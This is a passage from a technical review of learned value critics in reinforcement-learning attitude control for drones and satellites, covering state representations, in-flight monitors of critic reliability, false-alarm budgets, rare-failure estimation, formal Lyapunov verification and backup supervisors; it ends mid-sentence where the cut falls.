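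A rotation matrix avoids both problems. Its nine entries are sums of products of two quaternion components, such as $1-2(q_2^2+q_3^2)$, so flipping the quaternion's sign leaves them unchanged, and neighbouring attitudes always have similar matrices. The critic takes nine inputs instead of four. It may still need to represent a kink at 180°, where the shortest way back changes direction, because that kink comes from the control problem itself.

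Ntagkas and colleagues compared four kinds of input for networks that learned to align a rotating frame and to flip a quadrotor. They trained the networks from one fixed starting state, then tested them from that state and from random orientations, with five runs per input. They again scored performance by reward. In both tests, rotation matrices and quaternions performed about equally well, and better than three angles or a rotation vector (an axis multiplied by an angle). The quaternions' good result may not carry over to real flight, because the simulator stored the orientation as a matrix and converted it for the network, so the same attitude presumably always produced the same sign. A flight computer that tracks the quaternion continuously can arrive at the same attitude with either sign.

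A related study looked inside the critics. Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied how the controller expresses its output, the attitude to turn to next, and always used rotation matrices as inputs. The scores are average rewards over 50 training runs in a simple rotation task, with higher being better:

| Output | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
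|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation matrix | −5.4 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Quaternion | −11.5 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Three angles | −10.8 | −5.5 | −7.3 |
| Small turn from the current attitude | −5.4 | −2.9 | −3.5 |

Schuck and colleagues then plotted the SAC and TD3 critics' predictions for actions between $q$ and $-q$. Both critics gave $q$ and $-q$ nearly the same value, so they had learned that the two actions were equivalent. The difficulty was instead in training the actor, because the two correct actions lie in opposite directions and the critic's slopes push the actor towards both. The plots show that a critic can learn the ambiguity from data that contain both signs. In rarely visited states, the data may contain only one sign or neither.

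Small turns from the current attitude did well because the jumps in that representation occur at angles that a single step cannot reach. The advantage grew when the task covered more orientations. When a robot arm had to place a cube in random orientations, it succeeded 70% of the time with small turns, 54% with matrices, 47% with quaternions and 32% with small changes in three angles. For drones that stay nearly upright, small changes in three angles came second. A representation that works well in ordinary flight can therefore be a poor choice for recovery. For controllers that output torques directly, like those in the Delft studies, this choice applies only to the inputs.

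### Building in symmetry

A quadrotor that tilts to the north faces the same problem as one that tilts to the east, apart from the direction. An ordinary network has to learn both cases. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, built networks in which the two agree by construction. If $g$ is a rotation about the vertical, then

$$\hat V(gx) = \hat V(x), \qquad \pi(gx) = g\,\pi(x)$$

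so the predicted value does not change when the whole situation rotates, and the action rotates with it. One recorded tumble then trains the critic for every heading.

The symmetric networks learned faster and reached higher returns than ordinary ones with three learning algorithms, tested in 10 runs each. Yu and Lee scored position and heading errors and started each training episode within a one-metre cube, so the returns mostly reflect ordinary flight. The critic's accuracy at large tilts remains untested, though the symmetry should help there because each scarce sample counts for many states.

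Simple inputs can achieve much the same. Zhao and colleagues describe the attitude by the direction of gravity as seen from the vehicle, and give the critic the position and velocity in the vehicle's own axes. The gravity direction replaces the quaternion with three numbers that have no sign ambiguity, and the inputs leave out the heading. The critic can do without the heading because the task is to hover upright at any heading.

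Spacecraft designers already use one symmetry when they give the network the attitude error rather than the absolute attitude, because without disturbances only the difference between actual and commanded orientation matters. Using further symmetries requires the vehicle itself to be symmetric. If its moments of inertia and available torques are the same about two axes, experience with one axis applies to the other, but such symmetries don't let experience with 20° errors carry over to 150° errors. Faults can also break the symmetry. If the reaction wheel on one axis weakens, the same turn becomes harder about that axis, and a critic constrained to treat the axes alike cannot learn the difference, however much data it has.

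## Warning signals: can a controller tell that its critic is unreliable?

None of these remedies makes a critic accurate everywhere, so it would help to know during a flight when the critic is wrong. A controller cannot measure the value error, because the true value of a state becomes known only later, and only for the actions taken. Monitors therefore use substitutes, most commonly the TD error of the latest steps, the disagreement among several critics, and the distance of the current state from the training data. The first two work only if the critic is on board, and InnoCube, for example, carries only its policy network.

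### The running TD error

A monitor can compute the TD error in flight from the critic, the states before and after the step, the next action and the cost. In attitude control, the cost follows from the measured state and the torque, so this takes little extra computation. *DeepADMR* (2023), a fault detector for mobile radio networks, uses a critic in this way. The TD error should be small in conditions like those in training, so a large one suggests an unexpected next state or reward.

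An unexpected event is not the same as a wrong critic, however. Take the earlier vehicle that turns about one axis, and suppose that a collision turns it from 0.2 to 2.8 radians within a single step. The critics from the section on theory then produce these TD errors:

| Critic | Step of the collision | Following step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact everywhere | 32.2 | 0 |
| Continues along its tangent | 7.4 | 6.6 |
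| Reverts to the training average | 0.03 | 7.8 |

The exact critic gives the largest error on the first step because it correctly predicts the high cost of the new attitude. The critic that reverts to its average gives an error well within its normal range on that step, so the monitor detects nothing unusual until the first large cost arrives. A single large TD error is therefore weak evidence against the critic. A series of them is stronger evidence, although a lasting fault in the vehicle would produce a similar series.

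A monitor needs a longer window to detect value errors that produce only a small TD error at each step. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) compares a robot's value estimate from $k$ steps ago with the rewards since then plus the current estimate. When this difference changed sign, the robot had usually just made a mistake. For the do-nothing spacecraft of the first section, whose value error is −2.06, the one-step TD error is only 0.103. Over 20 steps, the discounted TD errors add up to 1.32, or 64% of the size of the value error, but the monitor has to wait 20 steps to compute this sum.

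Detecting a change from rewards alone would take longer still. In 168 trials with disturbed systems, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) found a median detection delay of 184 observation windows for a monitor of rewards and 42 for one that tracked individual transitions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a monitor that watches errors in predicted observations as well as predicted rewards, because rewards can be sparse or late. The monitor reports a change when either error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. The rolling mean also shifts with gradual wear, so a fault that develops slowly enough might never trigger the monitor.

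### Which TD error to record

Engineers who log "the TD error" may be logging either of two quantities. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call them explicit and implicit:

$$\delta^{e} = c + \gamma\,\hat Q_{\text{old}}(x',u') - \hat Q_{\text{old}}(x,u), \qquad \delta^{i} = \frac{\hat Q_{\text{new}}(x,u)-\hat Q_{\text{old}}(x,u)}{\alpha}$$

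The explicit error $\delta^{e}$ is the difference between a prediction and its target. The implicit error $\delta^{i}$ is the change a weight update made to the prediction, divided by the step size $\alpha$. In a lookup table the two are equal. For a linear critic with features $\phi$, updated on one sample, $\delta^{i}=\delta^{e}\,\|\phi\|^2$, so they differ unless the feature vector has length one.

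A monitor should record the explicit error for the transition just flown, before any update. If the critic's weights are frozen, the implicit error is zero however badly the flight is going. If the critic is still learning, the implicit error depends on both the explicit error and the critic's sensitivity to updates. For example, the straight-line critic from the section on small systems has features 1 and $\theta$, so an explicit error of 3 becomes an implicit error of 3.4 at 0.35 radians and 26.5 at 2.8 radians. Gradient clipping, as used in the ADHDP study, distorts the implicit error further. For this critic at 2.8 radians, clipping caps it at about 3, however large the explicit error is.

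Rojas and Lee measured the gap on a pendulum and on the Atari game Breakout, with four runs each. It was larger for the more nonlinear networks and shrank as training settled. They were estimating a long-run average reward, not studying monitors, and the implicit error worked better for that purpose. Their definitions also average over a batch and keep the signs, so errors of +10 and −10 cancel. A batch from a replay buffer contains data from past flights, so the averages in a training log are a poor substitute for a record of the current flight.

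For a controller that learns in flight, the implicit error might also be worth logging. A large explicit error with almost no implicit error would mean that the critic is hardly learning from the unexpected outcome.

### Disagreement among critics

With $N$ critics, the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of their predictions:

$$\sigma(x,u)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat Q_i(x,u)-\bar Q(x,u)\right)^2}$$

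where $\bar Q$ is their mean. This needs no cost and no next state. A monitor can compute it before the vehicle moves, and for several candidate actions, which is its great advantage over the TD error.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the value network's own uncertainty to detect unfamiliar states. Ensembles tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout, which estimates uncertainty from how much a single network's output varies when random units are switched off. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirmed this, and the ensembles became more accurate as the states became less familiar.

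Later results are more mixed. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) tested critic ensembles on a simulated four-legged robot whose mass was changed. The alarm threshold was based on the variances in 100 runs under familiar conditions. Two earlier ensemble methods failed to separate familiar from changed dynamics, and two others did so only at some stages of training. The group's own method did so at every stage. It penalizes a critic during training whenever its prediction matches its own TD target on data from a deliberately altered simulator, so the critics learn to be wrong on that data.

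The detector therefore depends partly on the alterations its designers chose. The penalty does not compare the critics with one another, so in principle they could all be wrong in the same way. Training also cannot remove a delay in detection. When a robot becomes heavier, its true value function changes immediately, but the critics receive only states and actions, so their disagreement cannot rise until the robot moves differently.

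Danesh and colleagues then used the variance as a check before deployment on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They recorded ten runs with a safe controller and computed the critics' variance on those data. The variance was too high for a new controller trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass, but acceptable for one trained with up to 3 kg. The second controller completed every 60-second trial on three floor surfaces, including trials with a 3 kg payload. They did not test the rejected controller on the real robot, so the trials do not show that the rejection was necessary.

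Critics trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, because their disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose four critics extrapolate roughly along their tangents and predict values of 7.6, 7.9, 8.1 and 8.3 for the vehicle at 2.8 radians, where the true value is 34. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.26, but their average error is 26, a hundred times as large.

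Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this effect in a released model that predicts the motion of a walking robot. The model's ensemble members are five output heads on one network, and they share 89% of their parameters. Their disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But even at a single step, the error was 8.3 times as large as the disagreement, and an interval of one standard deviation contained the true outcome 16% of the time, instead of the 68% expected of a calibrated model. Training five complete models independently roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement in long predictions, though part of that gain may come from their larger total size. The data came from ten recorded episodes of one robot and the model predicted motion rather than cost, but the mechanism is not specific to motion.

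Far from the data, disagreement between ensemble members can fail even to rank errors. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error on behaviour like that of the trained policy, but only 0.027 on random behaviour. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a possible reason. When networks fit a fixed set of data exactly, the spread of their predictions elsewhere comes from their random initial weights, and a training setting determines its size. *Position* (2026) derives an upper limit that depends on the number of members, but it applies to entropy-based measures, not to the standard deviation of predicted costs.

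In an extreme case described in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), all ensemble members start with the same weights, so their disagreement is zero whatever their error. The paper therefore uses the sum of the disagreement and the ensemble's squared distance from the TD target. This sum would also suit a monitor, although the distance is known only after the step.

### A planner that weights its critic by agreement

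A controller can also use disagreement to adjust its behavior continuously, without any alarm. Schoch and Ryll (2026) built such a controller in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*. Their experiment shows that a critic can help a planner, but also that agreement proves little about whether the critic is reliable.

The planner is an iterative linear-quadratic regulator. Like the method with which Ntagkas and colleagues planned turns, it fits quadratic value functions around a trial plan, improves the plan and repeats. The plan covers 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, or one second. A second network learns corrections to the planner's equations of motion. The critic enters at every step of the plan:

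$$Q^{\lambda}_i=(1-\lambda)\,\hat Q_i+\lambda\left(c_i+\gamma\,Q^{\lambda}_{i+1}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$ the planner ignores the critic. Schoch and Ryll lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.9 during training. The critic's influence compounds with each step, so at $\lambda=0.9$ the planner's own cost for the twentieth step has a weight of only 0.12 before discounting. The quadratic fits also use the critic's slopes and curvatures, so a bumpy critic can harm the plan even if its values are about right.

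The blended cost equals the critic's prediction for the first step, plus a weighted sum of the terms $c_i+\gamma\hat Q_{i+1}-\hat Q_i$, plus a correction for the last step. These terms are TD errors along the planned path. A monitor could log them before the vehicle moves, with almost no extra computation, whereas TD errors are usually available only after it has moved. However, any mistake in the model of motion would also affect these terms.

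The critic has four value heads, apparently on a shared three-layer network. Each training step updates one randomly chosen head towards targets computed from the other three. The planner uses the mean of the heads and multiplies the critic's contribution by

$$e^{-\kappa\sigma},\qquad \kappa=4$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the normalised outputs of the heads and their gradients. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 reduces the critic's influence to 67%, and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 to 14%. Including the gradients makes sense because the planner follows them. But for the four tangent critics above, the spread is only 3% of their mean. If one normalises by that mean and leaves out the gradients, the critic keeps 88% of its influence while its prediction is 77% too low.

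The test vehicle was a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a hover from a random pose, with a 0.15 kg payload hanging from a rod. The basic planner did not account for the payload's swinging and used wrong values for the vehicle's mass and inertia.

| Controller | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the basic model | 5% | 26,000 |
| Planner with learned motion corrections and critic | 79% | 4,700 |
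| Conventional adaptive controller | 94% | 5,600 |

The conventional controller computes its corrections from measured accelerations, which had no noise or delay in this test. It succeeded more often, but overshot more and settled more slowly.

The basic planner typically flew towards the target, set the payload swinging, tipped over late in the flight and crashed. One second of look-ahead was too short to reveal the danger in time. With the critic, the quadrotor approached more slowly and the swing stayed bounded. The two flights that Schoch and Ryll plot side by side started from different states, but 300 randomised runs show the same pattern. The spread of the trajectories shrank after the first moments when the planner used the critic, whereas the basic planner's trajectories spread out late in the flight and their average height drifted downwards.

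Learned motion corrections alone did not solve the task reliably, so the critic contributed. It is unknown whether the weighting by disagreement also contributed, because none of the reported comparisons switches it off. When the heads disagree, the weighting makes the planner rely more on its own one-second lookahead, which misses the tip-over.

Schoch and Ryll examined the critic at one moment of one planning run by varying the quadrotor's two horizontal coordinates and holding the other 19 inputs fixed. The four heads gave almost identical maps, and Schoch and Ryll interpret this agreement as certainty. The maps look sensible in one respect, since they place the lowest predicted cost short of the target, as they should for a vehicle that still has to brake at the given speed.

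Near-agreement is much weaker evidence. The heads are trained on the same transitions and use each other's predictions as targets, so their predictions move closer together whether or not they are right. The map shows that they have converged in one thin slice of the state space, which doesn't include large tilts or a wildly swinging payload. The replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, a tenth of what training used, so most of the early crashes had probably dropped out of it, although one flight in five still failed and added new ones. A better check would be the grid test suggested earlier for the pendulum, extended to large swing angles and applied to all four heads.

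### Distance from the training data

A novelty detector ignores the critic's predictions and checks whether the state is unusual. The simplest version stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training states and computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

which counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations. Those correlations matter in attitude control. A vehicle that is returning to its target has an angle and a rotation rate of opposite signs, so suppose their correlation in the data is −0.9. A state two standard deviations out in both variables has a distance of 2.1 if the vehicle is turning back and 8.9 if it is turning away, although each number on its own looks equally ordinary in both cases.

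The score can be computed as soon as the state is observed, before the controller acts. In the collision example, with training angles spread evenly from 0 to 0.35 radians, the vehicle arrives 26 standard deviations from the mean. The score would also be 26 if the critic were exact, because it measures how unfamiliar the state is rather than the critic's error. A low score where the critic is wrong is more dangerous than a high score where it is right. This can happen if the stored data include early training and the critic has since lost accuracy in some of those states, as with the neglected swing direction of de Bruin and colleagues' pendulum. The score should therefore be computed against the data the critic trained on recently.

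The state representation can also cause false alarms. A detector that takes raw quaternions will report a very large distance when $q$ flips to $-q$, although the vehicle has not moved. More flexible detectors do not assume that the data form a single elliptical cloud. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses random network distillation. One network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs, and a large copying error indicates an unfamiliar input. The method works on the policy's internal representation of the observations, needs only a few successful runs, and looks for several unusual observations in a row.

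### Detection and false-alarm rates

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison. It covers 15 detectors in six simulated control tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The main results include four faults: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator.

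| Detector | What it checks | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Likelihood of each transition, averaged over 20 steps | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| Ensemble of motion models | Predicted against actual next state | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single motion model | Predicted against actual next state | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions against each other | 34.5% | 27.1 |
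| Mahalanobis distance | State against training data | 38.5% | 53.1 |

The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delays belong to a different threshold, which about 5% of normal steps exceed. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, so the last two delays are not evidence of much detection at all. (Real alarms cluster, which lengthens the wait for a random one.)

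Detectors that wait for the outcome of a step did better than those that do not, so the one-step delay of a TD error probably matters much less than the weakness of the earlier signals. This is an inference, because none of the 15 detectors uses rewards or a critic, and the ensembles in the table predict motion. Three of the four faults also altered only the recorded sensor readings, and none put a healthy vehicle into a rare state. In a tumble with ordinary dynamics, a good motion model might predict every step correctly and raise no alarm, while the distance detector would react at once.

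The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, an earlier test by the same group on a simulated lunar lander, the ensemble of motion models was the best of eight detectors at scoring faulty steps above normal ones. But its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and its average delay in detecting a fault was 272 steps out of a possible 334. The later study used the 95th percentile instead and had a delay of 12.5 steps, though its tasks and faults were different.

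Scores also drift during normal runs. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun a third of the way through fault-free episodes, eight of the 15 detectors falsely detected one. Using a separate baseline for each time step removed these false detections and shortened ACTI's delay by 16 steps. For a satellite, the equivalent would be a baseline for each phase of a manoeuvre, since TD errors may well be larger at the start of a turn than during quiet pointing.

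### One false alarm in a thousand steps

Suppose a satellite makes one control decision per second, as InnoCube's training simulation did, and tumbles once in a year. Its monitor detects every tumble and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of normal steps. This false-alarm rate is lower than that of the three-standard-deviation rule, which a normally distributed score breaks once in 370 steps.

A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the monitor gives about 31,500 false alarms a year and one real alarm, for the tumble. That is about 86 false alarms a day, or six in every 95-minute orbit. If the alarms are independent and each interrupts the satellite's work for ten minutes, the satellite loses more than a third of its time.

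Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about 32 a year if successive steps were independent. They rarely are, because an odd sensor reading or a gust tends to last. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next step, about 7,900 interruptions a year remain.

It is better to set the false-alarm limit for the whole mission. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the probability of a false alarm over a long run of episodes instead of per step. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, the satellite's monitor would need a rate of about 1.6 in a billion per step, again assuming independence. Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds with 20 normal episodes per policy, at most 20,000 steps, which is too few to establish a rate much below one in 10,000. At one step per second and the required rate, the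 satellite would take nearly 20 years of normal flight, on average, to produce a single false alarm. A simulator can supply that many steps much sooner, but the threshold then depends on how accurately it reproduces the sensor noise.

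## Rare-failure estimates, formal verification and flight tests

A controller that has recovered from 1,000 simulated tumbles without a failure could still fail about once in 330. Let $p$ be its true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

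Measuring a rate takes many more trials than putting a limit on it. According to Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, a relative error of $\epsilon$ in a failure rate $\mu$ requires

$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\epsilon^2}$$

trials. For a rate of one in a million and an error of 10%, this is 100 million.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a satellite tumbles in one manoeuvre out of a million, three million simulated manoeuvres contain about three tumbles, and three recoveries are very weak evidence that the controller can recover. Engineers can get stronger evidence by separately bounding how often tumbles happen and how often the controller fails to recover from them. Suppose collisions cause a tumble in at most one manoeuvre in 10,000, and the controller recovers from 300 simulated tumbles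 out of 300. Failures of this kind then happen in at most about one manoeuvre in a million. Without this separation, the same bound would take three million simulated manoeuvres with no failures. However, engineers need another source for the collision rate, and the simulated tumbles have to resemble real ones.

### Searching for failures

Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used to train critics on rare events, also reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a failure rate. The simulator makes dangerous disturbances more frequent, and each run is weighted by its natural probability divided by its simulated probability. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

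An ideal search would produce nothing but failures, in their natural proportions, and a single run would then reveal the failure rate. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the vehicle fails at some point after state $x$. In a simulation that advances step by step, the ideal search multiplies the natural probability of each disturbance by

$$\frac{F(x')}{F(x)}$$

where $x'$ is the state to which the disturbance leads. A disturbance that doubles the danger becomes twice as likely. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, but it is a value function, with a cost of 1 for a failure, no other costs and no discounting. A program can therefore learn it with TD updates while it searches.

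*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this type, called accelerated policy evaluation (APE). APE stores $F$ in a Gaussian process, which predicts $F$ at a new state from that state's similarity to recorded ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues avoided a neural network partly because it might forget the few failures among the many ordinary samples, a problem de Bruin and colleagues had found in their pendulum controller.

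In the hardest test of APE, a simulated car turned left across the path of another vehicle controlled by the search. The true probability of a crash was 1.7 in a million. An ordinary simulation would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, while APE's estimate settled after about 1,000. Over five repetitions, the estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. The average was the right order of magnitude, but the estimates were imprecise. On a lunar lander that failed about once in 770 attempts, ordinary simulation gave estimates with a smaller spread than APE's.

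Xu and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the disturbances to resemble those in the worst runs so far. It produced crashes more often than APE did, but its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero. The same thing happened at an easier intersection where the true probability was 6.3%, so a few hundred ordinary runs would have exposed the error. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method concentrated on a subset of the possible crashes. A search that finds many failures may therefore still miss most kinds of failure.

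Corso and colleagues demonstrated this more clearly on an inverted pendulum that a fixed controller had to balance against random torques. The pendulum fell in about 2 of every 100,000 runs, equally often to the left and right. They compared the cross-entropy method with two new methods, one that adjusts the torques directly from the outcomes of complete runs and one that uses a learned value function. Each method had 50,000 runs per estimate, and they repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the true rate, for torques of continuously varying strength.

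| Method | One search distribution | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Complete runs | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Learned value function | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Ordinary simulation had an average error of 1.03, because 50,000 runs contain only about one fall. With a single search distribution, the method based on complete runs underestimated the rate by 51%. It typically found the falls to one side and missed those to the other. Its ten results had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so they agreed closely despite being wrong, as critics trained on the same data can.

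Using two search distributions fixed this, because each specialised in one direction. The remaining error of 10% is about as small as the experiment could detect, since the reference rate came from only about 98 falls in 5 million ordinary runs. The method with the learned value function improved less. Corso and colleagues think its replay buffer pushed each distribution towards covering both directions. In early experiments, both new methods failed when the disturbance had many components.

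*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports failures in a commercial autonomous trucking system in which ordinary simulation had found none. One of its two methods, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure. The other generates disturbances with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. Principal component analysis then identified a pattern of sensor noise common to the failures, which gives engineers a problem to fix.

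### Blind spots of a guided search

A learned $F$, like a critic, can underestimate the danger in states missing from its training data. If its estimate there is close to zero, the ratio $F(x')/F(x)$ steers the search away from those states, and the search can miss failures.

Suppose a satellite can fail in two ways, through a wheel fault (one manoeuvre in a million) or in a tumble after a collision (three in a million). The learned $F$ rates tumbles as harmless, so the search produces a wheel failure in half of its runs and a failed tumble in only one run out of 10 million. After 1,000 runs, the estimate is almost certainly close to one in a million, with an apparent statistical error of 3%, although the true rate is four in a million. A single failed tumble in those runs would have a weight of 30 and would raise the estimate to 3%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026),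 a study of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

A common precaution is to leave the natural disturbances unchanged in some of the runs. If 10% of the runs are natural, no weight can exceed 10, so a single run distorts the estimate less. But this does not help find the tumbles, because natural runs hardly ever contain one. Corso and colleagues saw no improvement from this precaution, and one explanation they give is that their natural runs never produced a failure.

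*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that a search can increase the frequency of failures even if its guide predicts inaccurately, as long as the guide ranks scenarios well enough by how close they come to failing. But a guide that rates every tumble as harmless also gets the ranking wrong. Engineers can reduce this risk by running several searches with separately trained guides and by starting some runs in states that are scarce in the training data. They should not use the controller's own critic as the only guide. Where that critic wrongly predicts a low cost, it may have misled the actor, and the search would then avoid the states in which the controller is most likely to fail.

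### Proving convergence for every state in a region

However many states engineers sample, the controller could still fail in a state between them. A proof can rule this out if the equations of motion are known. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function $L(x)$, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

$$L(g(x)) < L(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the next state under the controller. $L$ behaves like a store of energy that only drains.

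The condition usually holds in only part of the state space. Even if it holds throughout a box of states, a vehicle near the edge could lower $L$ while moving out of the box into unchecked states. Verifiers therefore use a level set, which contains all the states with $L(x) \le \rho$, and choose $\rho$ so that the set fits inside the box. Leaving this set would require $L$ to rise, so a vehicle that starts inside it must stay there and approach the target.

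*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier checks this. The program accepts only box-shaped regions, so engineers use it to prove that every state in the box either has $L(x) > \rho$ or satisfies the condition. It computes a linear lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the check on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples, and reports an inconclusive result if time runs out.

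The vehicle from the earlier examples, which turns about one axis, shows why splitting helps and how many pieces it can require. Its controller multiplies the angle $\theta$ by 0.9 at each step. With $L=\theta^2$, each step lowers $L$ by $0.19\,\theta^2$, so the condition holds. But a crude verifier that bounds $L(x)$ and $L(g(x))$ separately over the whole range from 0.1 to 2.8 radians finds only that $L(x)$ is at least 0.01 and $L(g(x))$ is at most 6.35, which doesn't prove that $L$ decreases. It succeeds on any piece whose upper end is less than 1.11 times its lower end, so it needs 32 pieces to cover the range. If six state variables needed 32 pieces each, the total would be about a billion. Linear bounds need far fewer pieces because they use the fact that $L(x)$ and $L(g(x))$ depend on the same angle, but the number still grows quickly with the number of variables. Close to the target,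 the pieces would have to become arbitrarily small, so verifiers allow a small tolerance there or leave out a small neighbourhood.

An inaccurate value function can still serve as a Lyapunov function. The tangent critic from the section on theory underestimates the cost at 2.8 radians by 26, but its prediction is zero at the target and rises steadily with the angle. The prediction therefore falls at every step as the vehicle turns back, so this critic would pass the check at every angle. The critic that predicts a constant would fail. A designer can therefore prove that a controller recovers from a large error even if its critic's prediction of the recovery cost is badly wrong.

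### What size of system the tools can handle

Published proofs of this kind mostly concern small systems. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verified controllers for six, including an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. Their proofs allow for disturbances up to a known strength. A constantly disturbed system can't settle exactly on its target, so they require $L$ to fall only outside a small ball around the target, which guarantees that the system ends up close to it. They also limit how steeply the networks' outputs can change, which makes the networks less flexible but gives the verifier tighter bounds and makes it run much faster.

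*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used a solver to verify a controller that holds an iron ball in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again uses the planar quadrotor, which has six. To make verification easier, a small neural network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion. A proof about this approximation applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

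A rigid spacecraft also has six state variables, about as many as the systems in these examples. InnoCube's controller is harder to verify because its network takes 39 inputs, including wheel speeds, the magnetic field and most of the previous second's measurements. Djebko and colleagues list formal verification among the topics that need more research. Any verified region for a continuous controller also leaves out some states, because orientations wrap around and no such controller can bring a rigid body to rest at its target from every state.

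### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis has a more limited goal, which is to determine which states a vehicle could reach within a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues enclose the starting states in a box, compute a second box that contains every possible next state, and repeat this from the second box. If none of the boxes touches a forbidden state, the vehicle is safe for that many steps. The boxes tend to grow too large because each one includes corners that the vehicle can't reach, and the next box must also cover every state that could follow from those corners.

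Engineers who have a simulator but no usable equations can get a statistical version. They simulate many runs, draw a tube around the paths with some margin, and then simulate $n$ new runs. If all the new runs stay inside the tube, the $3/n$ rule applies. For example, if 3,000 new runs all stay inside, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of future runs will leave the tube.

The test runs have to be new. If engineers take the range of final angles from $n$ runs and test it on those same runs, every run necessarily falls inside it. In that case, the correct 95% bound on the share of future runs outside the range is about $4.7/n$, and it is looser for a tube with many adjustable dimensions.

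All the dangerous starting states could lie within the remaining 0.1%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore directs the simulations towards starting states that are likely to lead to failure but that random sampling would rarely pick. It then uses the weighted results to certify a failure probability for a proposed set of safe starting states.

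### Handing over while recovery is possible

A simple, formally verified backup controller can protect a vehicle that normally flies with a much more complicated learned controller. A supervisor, a small program that runs alongside the learned controller, monitors the state and switches to the backup before the vehicle leaves the region from which the backup can recover. The safety argument depends on the supervisor, the backup and the model of the vehicle, and needs no assumptions about the learned controller or its critic.

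The supervisor has to switch early enough for the backup to stop the vehicle. Suppose a satellite's telescope must never point at the Sun, which is 40° away, and the satellite is turning towards it at a rate $\omega$. Within the torque limit set for InnoCube's flights, its wheels can change the rotation about the hardest axis by about $a = 0.8°$ per second every second. If detection and switching take a time $t$, and the learned controller keeps accelerating the wrong way until then, the backup can stop in time only if

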